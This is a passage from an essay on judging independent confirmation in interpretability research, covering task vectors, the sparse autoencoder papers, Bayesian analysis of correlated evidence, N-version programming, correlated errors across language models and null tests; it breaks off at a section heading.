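Other researchers compared the two procedures in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and seven datasets. In the standard setting, with one insertion at the last token of the middle layer, the task vector scored 37.8% and the function vector 37.3%. Their scores differed much more in other settings, which suggests that the two vectors are not the same thing. When the team inserted the vectors at every fourth layer, the task vector scored 19.2% and the function vector 6.1%. When the team inserted them into prompts that already contained eight examples, the scores were 56.1% and 74.8%, both lower than the model's score of slightly under 80% with no vector inserted.

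The team also trained a vector directly, adjusting its numbers to make the model answer correctly. It scored 83.5% in the standard setting. The two extracted vectors tied at less than half that score, so they hadn't both reached the limit of what one vector can do. Two different vectors could easily get the same score at that level.

Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared where in a prompt task vectors and function vectors can be found. Task vectors worked when taken from the colon just before an answer and mostly failed when taken from other formatting tokens. Function vectors showed the same pattern in the Qwen3 models, and the team concluded that the two procedures extract similar kinds of representation. In the Gemma 3 models, task vectors worked, but the team could not get function vectors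 to work at all. They suspect but have not confirmed that the way these models rescale their activations leaves the added vector too weak. If so, the procedure is at fault, and the failure does not show that the heads carry nothing.

A model may also represent the same task in several places, in which case two groups could both truthfully report finding "the task representation" without having found the same one. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions ("Map a country to its capital city") as well as from examples. The two sets of 20 highest-scoring heads had only 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models they studied and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) selected heads in two ways, by their effect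 on the answer and by whether they represent a concept in the same way across prompt formats, and found almost no overlap among the top 20. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) described another set of heads that represent tasks, also largely separate from the function-vector heads.

Later papers are a poor guide to whether the groups found the same thing separately, because they describe the relationship between the findings in different ways. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) credits both groups with showing that certain attention heads are responsible for in-context learning, although Hendel's group studied whole hidden states, not heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) presents task vectors as an "alternative account" to function vectors. *Understanding Task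 Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts both as concurrent work, along with a third group's "in-context vectors".

A shared term can cause the same trouble. For some years, the prevailing view was that in-context learning depends mainly on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models. Accuracy on tasks with a few examples depended mostly on the function-vector heads. But an influential older study had used "in-context learning" to mean how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. The two lines of work had seemed to contradict each other largely because they used the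 same term for different measurements, which could also make two groups seem to agree.

One practical way to check this is to write down each group's main claim as a sentence that the other group's data could contradict. Both October 2023 papers fit a sentence like "a single vector, taken from a model's activations while it reads examples, can make the model do the task without them". That is a real finding that both groups made, but the claims about compression and about particular heads each came from only one group.

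### The two autoencoder papers, item by item

The sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 are a better example of groups finding the same thing. The main claim of both is that an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty finds features that people can interpret more easily than neurons. Their methods differ, and a member of the Cunningham team described the differences in a comparison soon afterwards.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
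|---|---|---|
| Activations | mainly the residual stream | the MLP's neurons |
| Language model | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters, public | one-layer transformer, trained for the study |
| Encoder and decoder | tied (one table of weights) | untied (two tables), with an extra offset |
| Training loss | squared error plus sparsity penalty | the same |
| Signs of success | automated interpretability scores, locating the features behind a behaviour, case studies | automated interpretability scores, inspection of when features are active, effects on output, share of the layer's work explained |

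The choice of activations probably matters most. The MLP's activations have been through a ReLU, so they are never negative, while the residual stream is a running sum that can take either sign. A technique that depended on a quirk of one might well have failed on the other. It gave interpretable features on both, which is mildly encouraging, and one of Cunningham's co-authors also got it to work on attention outputs.

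An autoencoder with tied weights uses the same direction to detect a feature and to write it back. With untied weights, the two directions can differ. Suppose features A and B never occur together but their directions overlap a bit. An untied encoder can detect A by measuring along A's direction and subtracting some of what it measures along B's, which removes interference from B. The people involved weren't sure whether this is an advantage. One member of the Cunningham team thought tied weights are closer to how an MLP would read a feature, but another wasn't persuaded.

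Bricken and colleagues had a related worry, that classical dictionary-learning algorithms might be too strong. These algorithms search step by step for the best sparse solution, and might recover features that the language model can't read from its own activations. The group chose an autoencoder because its structure is much like an MLP layer's, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features apart, and because it copes with very large datasets. Neither reason depends on another group having made the same choice.

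So the teams used different models, different activations and somewhat different autoencoders, but they trained the autoencoders with the same kind of loss. The table doesn't show that Anthropic's language model and the Pythia models were both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Features that reflect the make-up of that collection could turn up in both studies.

### Where the idea came from

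The papers appeared within three weeks of each other, which leaves little time for copying experiments on this scale. But the idea had been public for a year, so the groups could have copied that.

Its recent history starts with Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022. The paper demonstrated superposition and listed three strategies for dealing with it: building models without superposition, using dictionary learning to find the features afterwards, or combining the two. Three months later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), working at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried the dictionary-learning strategy in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They gave Anthropic's results as their motivation. They made artificial activations out of features they had chosen themselves, and found that a very simple autoencoder with a sparsity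 penalty could recover those features. On activations from a real language model, the results were much less clear. Their follow-up, *Minor sparse coding update*, reported work from January and February 2023 on a tiny language model, where the results looked more like those on artificial data.

The interim report is closely linked to the work of Cunningham and colleagues, because Lee Sharkey contributed to both. Its link to Anthropic's work is harder to trace. The report thanks Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments. Other researchers who repeated the toy experiment and released code for it mentioned that Bricken, at Anthropic, had also replicated it. Bricken and colleagues call their autoencoder "similar to" Sharkey's and write that the interim reports "independently investigated" the approach in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

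The member of the Cunningham team who compared the papers thought instead that both teams had followed the lead of the interim report, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. The public record doesn't settle how much influence it had. Anthropic had named dictionary learning as an option before the report came out and went on to try several versions of it, so its researchers might have tried autoencoders anyway. But the report may have persuaded them that such a simple autoencoder was worth trying.

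Both lines go back further. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and a word with several meanings gets a single list that mixes them. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described these embeddings as a "superposition" of the meanings, and used sparse coding, the same family of techniques, to separate them. Anthropic's paper acknowledges a good deal of earlier dictionary learning on the activations of neural networks. By 2023, then, anyone who read the literature could find the tool, the hypothesis and a demonstration that the tool suited the hypothesis.

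One company's paper suggested an approach, a few people who knew each other's work tried it, and two teams finished at about the same time. This account fits the history better than that of one online commenter, who took the coincidence as a sign that the field had entered a period of multiple discovery. The teams' agreement adds very little evidence that the approach was worth trying. It adds more that the features are easier to interpret than neurons, because each team made its own measurements on its own model.

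### A checklist of shared causes

The same kind of search will work in other cases. A shared cause is anything that would make groups agree whether or not the method works, and most of the common ones leave traces.

| Shared cause | Where to look | The autoencoder papers of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | citations in both papers, then what those works cite; blog posts and interim reports | *Toy Models of Superposition* for both; the interim report for one, perhaps for both |
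| Hypothesis | introductions, especially what they assume without a test | superposition |
| Model and data | methods sections, model cards, dataset descriptions | different models, both trained on the Pile |
| Code | repositories, their first commits and what they import or copy | no clear sign that they shared any |
| Metric | evaluation sections, and who first defined each score | different mixtures, both including automated interpretability scores |
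| People and funders | author lists, acknowledgements, earlier affiliations | Sharkey on the interim report and one paper; Bricken a commenter on the report and an author of the other |
| AI assistants | disclosure statements, methods sections, commit messages | both teams had language models write and score feature descriptions, with OpenAI's method in one case and Anthropic's Claude in the other |

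The date on a paper shows when its authors finished, but what matters is when they had the idea and whom they had talked to by then. The first commit in a repository, an early talk or an interim report is often closer to when they had the idea. The two vector papers came out a day apart, which is too short a time for either group to have read the other's paper and then run its own experiments. But both groups could still have heard the same talk beforehand.

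Acknowledgements are easy to skip, but they were among the most informative items in the autoencoder case. Without the line that thanks Bricken, an outsider would have had much less reason to think that anyone at Anthropic knew about the interim report early on. A missing citation shows very little; Wallis, for example, did not cite the handbook he had in his office.

AI assistants are the newest influence that groups may share, and the least documented. If two groups ask the same model for hypotheses, or have it write their analysis code, they may get the same idea or the same bug without being in touch. Using models from different companies helps less than one would hope, because different models also tend to make the same mistakes. If a paper doesn't say what an assistant contributed, it is fair to ask its authors.

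An item on the list is a reason for doubt only if it could have produced the agreement. A shared funder might explain why two groups picked the same topic, but it would hardly explain why both found that a vector from one run changes the answer in another. A shared metric could easily explain that agreement if it gives good scores to anything.

The vectors of October 2023 do rather well on this check. The groups worked at different institutions, reached their vectors by different routes, and thanked different funders: the European Research Council for one group, and Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation for the other. Both used GPT-J, chose several of the same tasks, such as antonyms and capital cities, and decoded their vectors into words with the same older technique, but there is no obvious counterpart to the interim report between them. The autoencoder teams found much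 the same thing but did not work very separately. The vector teams worked more separately, but their findings were only partly the same.

### Casper's complaint about reinvention

Tracing citations works only if researchers cite what came before, and some critics think that interpretability researchers often don't. In early 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that the part of the field concerned with AI safety tended to isolate itself from the rest. He wrote that most of its work came from a few places, and that personal ties and one online forum held it together. He had often heard its members advise newcomers to start projects without spending much time reading. He thought the community had reinvented or renamed existing work as a result.

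His fullest example is superposition itself, a problem that two groups of researchers ended up working on under different names. Machine-learning researchers outside the safety community had been studying "entangled" representations, in which neurons mix several factors, since at least 2012, and had produced enough work to fill a survey. Papers from the safety community in 2017 and 2020 described polysemantic neurons but barely discussed that work. Casper traced related ideas back to a 1989 study of "distributed coding". He granted that the authors seemed to know about entanglement and later discussed related work much more thoroughly.

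He had several more cases:

- Working out what algorithm a network has learned resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples of what they should do. Computer scientists have long known that this is very hard to scale up.
- In 2022 a safety team proposed an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that each would be easier to interpret. AlexNet, a famous image network from 2012, already used a form of such competition.
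- Some researchers look for the important part of a network by deleting whatever a task doesn't need. That is a form of network compression, which has its own literature.
- A method called contrast-consistent search, which looks in a model's activations for signs that a statement is true or false, is a kind of probing, and Casper thought that the paper proposing it had not engaged with earlier work on probes.
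- Finding out whether a model is deceptive is, he argued, almost the same technical problem as finding a trojan, a harmful behaviour that somebody has planted in a network to appear on a certain cue.

The replies were mixed. One reader agreed strongly, adding that the safety researchers who proposed causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations, seemed not to have engaged deeply with closely related academic work on causal abstraction. Others thought that Casper had stretched the resemblances. One wrote that it was possible but far from obvious that understanding a network requires program synthesis, and that calling the work a reinvention was much too strong. Another pointed out that a trojan makes a network behave very differently when a cue appears, whereas deception depends on the reasoning behind an action and may not change behaviour sharply. One reader rejected the whole premise,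 arguing that reinventing and reframing things is valuable. Casper said that he didn't know a good argument for that view and asked to hear one.

Superposition is a strong example of groups finding the same thing, because the literatures on superposition and entanglement both describe units that mix several factors. But under the superposition hypothesis, a network also stores more features than it has neurons, which entanglement does not require. The objection about trojans has some merit, since different problems can call for similar tools.

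### Whether ignorance makes a rediscovery stronger

Suppose Casper is right, and a group rediscovers something because it hasn't read the literature. The duplicated work could still be an independent confirmation of a kind that is otherwise hard to get, because a group that has never heard of the earlier paper can't be influenced by it. Researchers who have read the paper know what answer to expect, may borrow its procedure, and may stop looking for mistakes once that answer appears.

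A second group's confirmation is evidence only if the result could have come out differently. Arora's group found mixed meanings in word embeddings, and other researchers later found mixed neurons in image networks. If the later researchers had been unaware of the earlier work, their finding would be fairly good evidence that such mixing is common, because the networks and the methods used to study them were so different. Coining a second word for entanglement confirms nothing, because researchers could have done that whatever they observed.

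Not knowing about earlier work also rules out only one item on the checklist, the predecessor. Two groups that have never heard of each other can still use the same dataset and the same misleading metric. A group that skips the literature also misses the warnings in it. Casper mentions a 2020 result in which researchers took networks with random weights and, without training them, deleted the weights that hurt performance on a task. The remaining network could do the task. So a part of a network that can do a task in isolation may not be what does that task in the full network. Researchers who know this result will want a further test before claiming to have found a mechanism. Two groups that don't know it can make the same mistake independently, and their agreement will look like support.

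If Casper's description of the community is accurate, convergence between two groups inside it should count as weaker evidence, because they read the same forum, know one another and share hunches. Convergence between one of these groups and outsiders should count for more, but people are also most likely to miss it, because the outsiders will have used different words. Finding it requires searching for "entanglement" as well as "superposition", and "compression" as well as "circuits".

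## How far agreement should raise confidence

To compare cases like the autoencoder papers and the vector papers of 2023, we need to know how much the independence of the papers should raise our confidence in a method. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and the increase is often smaller than people expect.

### Two reports of success

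Suppose a new interpretability method has, before anyone tests it, a 0.3 chance of being faithful to what the network computes. A group testing a faithful method reports success with probability 0.8, since even a good method sometimes fails. A group testing an unfaithful one reports success with probability 0.3, because its test may be lenient or its results lucky. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly general.

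The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If $F$ means that the method is faithful, $\bar F$ that it isn't, and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\bar F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\bar F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \bar F)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the method is faithful than if it is not. The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. One report of success has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or 2.7, which raises the odds to 1.14 and the probability to 0.53. If a second group independently reports success, the two ratios multiply to 7.1, and the probability rises to 0.75.

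"Independently" here means that if we already knew whether the method was faithful, one group's report would not help us predict another's. Two groups that copied the same faulty code would break this condition. When we don't know whether the method is faithful, one group's success can still make another's more likely. Before any reports, the chance that a given group will succeed is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.45. Once one group has succeeded, the chance for the next is 0.57, because the method is now more likely to be faithful.

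The strictness of the test matters as much as the number of groups. If an unfaithful method had only a 0.1 chance of passing, a single report would have a ratio of 8, higher than two groups together achieved with the laxer test. If an unfaithful method had a 0.7 chance of passing, two independent reports would raise the probability only from 0.3 to 0.36. The scores that Heap and colleagues obtained from random networks suggest that some interpretability tests are about that lax or laxer.

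### When the second group echoes the first

Now suppose the second group reuses the first group's code and data, shares its expectations, and would report whatever the first group reported. Its report adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 0.53.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let $e$ be the probability that the second report is only an echo. The likelihood ratio for two successes is then

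$$\frac{0.8}{0.3} \times \frac{e + 0.8(1-e)}{e + 0.3(1-e)}$$

If the second group echoes the first group half the time, the ratio is 3.7 and the probability is 0.61. So a half-independent group gives only about a third of the boost of a fully independent one.

Nobody can measure $e$ for two research groups, but a search for shared code, data, people and assumptions gives a rough idea of it, which may be enough. The probability that the method is faithful is 0.69 if $e$ is 0.2 and 0.56 if $e$ is 0.8. In either case, the two reports make the method somewhat more likely than not to be faithful, but leave it far from certain.

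### A shared error sets a ceiling

A more serious problem is an error that misleads every group, such as a metric that gives good scores to anything. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that an unfaithful method fools everyone. However many groups report success, the probability that they all do so is at least 0.2 if the method is unfaithful and at most 1 if it is faithful. The likelihood ratio therefore never exceeds 5, and the probability that the method is faithful never exceeds 0.68, so a hundred groups that share this risk provide less evidence than two groups that don't.

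A 0.95 probability that the method works is possible only if the chance of a shared error is below about 0.023. Adding groups doesn't lower that chance, but changing the test might.

Even 0.68 is too generous for the running example, because it assumes that every group succeeds with a faithful method. If each group succeeds only 80% of the time, unanimous success gradually becomes suspicious. To keep one group's overall chance of false success at 0.3, suppose that when there is no shared error, an unfaithful method fools each group separately with probability 0.125. For $n$ groups that all succeed, the ratio is

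$$\frac{0.8^n}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^n}$$

When every group succeeds, the likelihood ratio in favor of the method is 2.7 for one group, 3.0 for two and 2.5 for three. At eight groups it drops below 1, so unanimous success is evidence against the method. Ten separate attempts with a faithful method should produce about two failures, and if there are none, something may be producing success whether or not the method is faithful. The exact numbers don't deserve much weight, since a faithful method might be so easy to use that everyone does succeed. Still, when everyone gets a result that ought to be hard to get, it makes sense to look for a common fault.

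### The groups that say nothing

Groups that fail with a method often drop it and publish nothing. So we may know that at least two groups succeeded without knowing how many tried. The table shows how this affects the running example, assuming the groups are independent and share no error.

| Groups that tried | Likelihood ratio if at least two succeeded | Probability that the method is faithful |
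|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.34 |

If ten groups try a method, at least two will succeed 85% of the time even if the method is unfaithful, so hearing about two successes is almost no evidence that it is faithful. If we then learned that the other eight had all failed, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 0.0003, because a faithful method would hardly ever fail eight times in ten. The two published papers would be the same however many other groups had tried the method and whatever they had found, so it is worth asking who else tried it before giving the papers much weight.

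### Independent lies

Philosophers of science call this kind of agreement robustness. They consider a result robust if scientists can reach it by several different routes, but they disagree about how different the routes must be.

The debate goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Mathematical models in biology make simplifications known to be false, such as a constant environment, so it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins recommended treating a problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

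Levins's examples are more careful than the slogan. In one, two rather different models implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. Levins noticed that both models calculated the best possible population and left out genetics, so he added a third that included it. In another, he did not trust the agreement between two models which implied that a species with a higher growth rate would have a smaller average population. He traced both results to a shared feature, which made fast-growing populations also shrink faster when they were too large. In the simpler model, adding a term for deaths from outside predators could reverse the result.

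The philosopher William Wimsatt later gave a short argument for robustness, which Schupbach reports in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If each of $n$ routes misleads us with probability $p_0$, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead us is $p_0^n$, which shrinks with every route added. In the running example, $p_0$ is 0.3, so two groups give 0.09. This is the probability of two false successes if the method is unfaithful. The probability that the agreed result is wrong is 0.25, which also depends on the prior and on the probability of two successes if the method is faithful. Wimsatt concluded that adding routes always increases reliability, but this doesn't hold if the routes may share an error. In the example above, adding the third group lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.52.

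### Orzack and Sober's objection

The best-known attack on Levins is *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), by the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober. They concluded that robustness has a "highly problematic" bearing on whether a claim is true. They argued, as Schupbach explains, that models built by Levins's recipe can't be independent, because the recipe requires them to share an assumption. Orzack and Sober also objected that robustness is a way of confirming claims without observing anything, since it only compares models with one another.

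The objection asks for too much if independence means that one success must not make another more likely. Even the ideal pair of groups in the running example fails that test, because one success raises the chance of the next from 0.45 to 0.57. But the objection about the common assumption is a good one. If the assumption itself can produce the result, it is a shared error and the ceiling applies. For example, autoencoders that differ in their details but all penalise activity in the same way can show that a finding doesn't depend on those details, but not that it doesn't depend on the penalty. The complaint about observation matters less here, since interpretability researchers measure real networks, though they may all measure them badly in the same way.

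Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied mostly by rejecting their approach. He said that he had been describing how scientists build models over time, and that formal analysis freezes this process "into things". He repeated that an inference becomes more reliable when several models jointly support it, which he said had seemed to him so obvious as to be trivial. He is right about two groups in the running example, as long as the second is not just copying the first and there is no shared error. But the ratio could still be anywhere between 2.7 and 7.1, and he gives no help in choosing a value.

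The philosopher Michael Weisberg defended robustness differently, arguing in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that robust theorems have some degree of confirmation even without direct evidence for them. In *Going Outside the Model* (2010), Bycroft says that neither Weisberg nor Levins answered the real criticism, which is how to make sure that the models are independent. That seems right, and it is also difficult to make sure that research groups are independent.

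### When one source beats two

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy is the intuitive claim that two independent instruments are better than one instrument used twice. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that it has exceptions, since a hypothesis can sometimes gain more support from a single instrument than from several independent ones. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, also by Bovens and Hartmann, compares ways of getting support from instruments that might be faulty.

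In the simplest version of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability $r$ and then always gives the right answer. Otherwise it answers at random, and reports success with probability $a$ each time, whatever the truth. The likelihood ratios for two successes are

$$\text{one instrument, used twice: } \frac{r+(1-r)a^2}{(1-r)a^2} \qquad \text{two instruments: } \left(\frac{r+(1-r)a}{(1-r)a}\right)^2$$

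Setting $r$ to 0.5 and $a$ to 0.6 reproduces the running example, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.3. Two instruments then give stronger evidence, with a ratio of 7.1 and a probability of 0.75, compared with 3.8 and 0.62 for one instrument used twice. The order reverses if instruments are rarely reliable and faulty ones rarely report success. With $r$ and $a$ both at 0.1, one instrument used twice gives a ratio of 12.1 and a probability of 0.84, while two instruments give 4.5 and 0.66. A faulty instrument would hardly ever report success twice, so two successes from the same instrument are good evidence that it works, whereas with two instruments there is only one result to support the reliability of each. In this version, using one instrument twice gives stronger evidence whenever $r+(1-r)a$ is below one half, which means that an instrument would usually fail to report success on a faithful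 method.

The exception supports rerunning the same analysis only if faulty instruments give random results. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that variety regains its advantage if an unreliable source is biased, so that it errs in the same direction every time. A bug in an analysis script, or a metric that favours any sparse output, is far more like a bias than a source of random results. In the running example, rerunning a biased procedure leaves the ratio at 2.7 however often it succeeds. Claveau also found that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail when sources are only partly independent, as research groups nearly always are, so variety doesn't automatically help even when unreliable sources are biased.

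### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks philosophers have relied too much on independence. His main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen from a plant with unusually shaped grains and thought the plant might be special. Then he saw it in other kinds of pollen. Something about living matter could still have been the cause, but powdered minerals moved too. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the particles kept moving. By the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin could conclude that the cause lay in the liquid itself.

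Many of these experiments were nearly identical, so a fault in one would probably have affected others. They fail every usual test of independence, yet the series was convincing because each experiment ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. On Schupbach's account, a new way of reaching a result adds support if we would expect the same result under the favoured hypothesis and a different one under some surviving rival. How much support it adds depends on how plausible that rival was beforehand and how well it had fitted the evidence until then.

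In the running example, the main rival explanation for the groups' agreement is the shared error. Its prior probability is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and if it is present, every group will report success. After two reports, researchers could have a third group use the same procedure, or they could run a test to expose the shared error, such as applying the method to a network known to lack what the method is supposed to find. Suppose the method passes this test 80% of the time if it is faithful, 5% of the time if its success comes from the shared error, and 12.5% of the time if it is unfaithful without the shared error.

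| | Before any report | After two reports | After a third report of the same kind | After passing the new test instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Unfaithful, shared error | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Unfaithful, no shared error | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Passing one well-chosen test would raise confidence in the method more than agreement from any number of further groups could. Failing it would lower the probability that the method works to 0.21. The calculation doesn't require a new group to run the test, so the original authors could do it themselves, although outsiders may be more willing to look for a rival explanation.

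This account suits interpretability better than the others because it gives a practical way to judge a second result, by asking which explanation of the first result it has ruled out. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the rival explanation, so tests aimed at other explanations will miss a shared error that nobody has imagined. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, also sees limits to the account when the routes to a result are theoretical models rather than experiments.

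### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The amounts of dependence so far have been made up, but software engineers have measured dependence because some safety systems rely on it being low. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently.

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same written specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student because a single set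 could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, independence implies that the probability of two or more failing on the same input is

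$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

where the two subtracted terms are the chances of no failure and of exactly one. From the measured failure rates, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this should have happened on about 127 of the million inputs. It happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

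As far as anyone knows, the students had not copied from one another, and a preliminary analysis found every common fault at both universities. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form, and they remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

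Two research groups with no people, code or data in common can still make the same mistake because they are working on the same problem. Finding no shared causes therefore doesn't justify setting $e$ to zero. The experiment used one small program written by students, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it, so we can't assume the factor of ten holds elsewhere.

### How often AI systems err alike

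AI systems now write much of the code in research and increasingly choose and run the experiments. If two groups use them, whether the groups' work is independent depends partly on the AI systems, and that part is easier to study.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. A common fault this time was drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. When two programs from different agent systems both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs more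 than half the time.

Voting still helped, with groups of three programs averaging 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two better ones could outvote it, so these averages overstate how much voting would help among programs of similar quality. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when the programs came from a single model.

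The same thing happens with questions unrelated to code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better assistants therefore don't necessarily make research groups more independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, though the vote also included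 the weaker models.

Some of these measurements fit straight into the running example. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate at which both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

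With both rates at 0.3, this is $0.09 + 0.21\rho$, which equals the chance of two false successes when the second group echoes the first with probability $\rho$. A measured correlation can therefore be used as $e$.

When the team used one kind of probe to read each model's verdict from its activations, the average correlation across 15 models was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two research groups were that dependent, their agreement would raise the probability of faithfulness to 0.64 or 0.67 respectively, compared with 0.75 if they were fully independent. This is only an illustration, since judging single claims is much simpler than carrying out a study, but it suggests that using assistants from two different companies gains rather little. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that mixing families made almost no consistent difference to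 how often two models accepted the same false claim. Reading activations instead of written answers reduced shared mistakes from 13% of false claims to 9%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as closely correlated as those in the written answers.

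## Looking for an error that all the groups share

Researchers usually test for a shared error with a null test, in which they run the method on a system that they know lacks what the method is meant to find. If the method appears to find it anyway, its successes elsewhere are weak evidence that it works, however many groups report them.

In a famous null test from 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Under a standard analysis of the time, the signal in some parts of the salmon's brain seemed to follow the task. A scan covers so many places that some will seem to respond by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number tested, which this one didn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from the study.

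### How to run a null test

For a neural network, the test has four steps:

1. Choose what to randomise. Random numbers in place of all the weights show whether the method's output depends on anything the network learned. Randomising one layer shows whether it depends on that layer. Shuffling the labels in the training data and retraining shows whether it depends on the link between inputs and right answers.
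2. Decide what difference between the real and the random network would count, before seeing any results.
3. Run the whole procedure again without changing it. This includes fitting a new probe or autoencoder, because one fitted to the real network would fail on a random one for uninteresting reasons.
4. Compare the real network's score with the scores of several random ones.

If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random ones, the comparison gives a p-value of

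$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B+1}$$

where the symbol # counts the random networks that score at least as high as the real one. With 20 random networks that all score lower, $p$ is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to probes, with 100 random networks for each task. On film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Other layers may still carry that information, since much of it is available from the words themselves. Probes can also read the latitude and longitude of a place from a model's activations on its name, which might suggest that the model has learned a map of the world. For that task, the random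 networks kept the trained token embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Probes did better on the last layers of the trained model than on those of the random networks, so the trained layers add some information about location to what the embeddings already contain.

A null test can be too easy to pass. A good one keeps everything that might produce the score by itself and removes only what the claim is about. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, rejected shuffling each physical quantity across the points on a grid, because shuffling destroys smoothness and so every smooth quantity passed. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of their scores. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), however, shuffling was the stricter test.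 The shuffled labels went through the same fitting procedure as the real ones, and were harder to beat than a random direction with typical statistics.

When a language model does the interpreting, it needs a way to report that it found nothing. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers asked Claude to work out from a network's weights what task the network had learned. They mixed in untrained networks and always offered "untrained / random weights" as an answer. If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, its answer comes from its expectations rather than the weights.

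### Saliency maps that survived random weights

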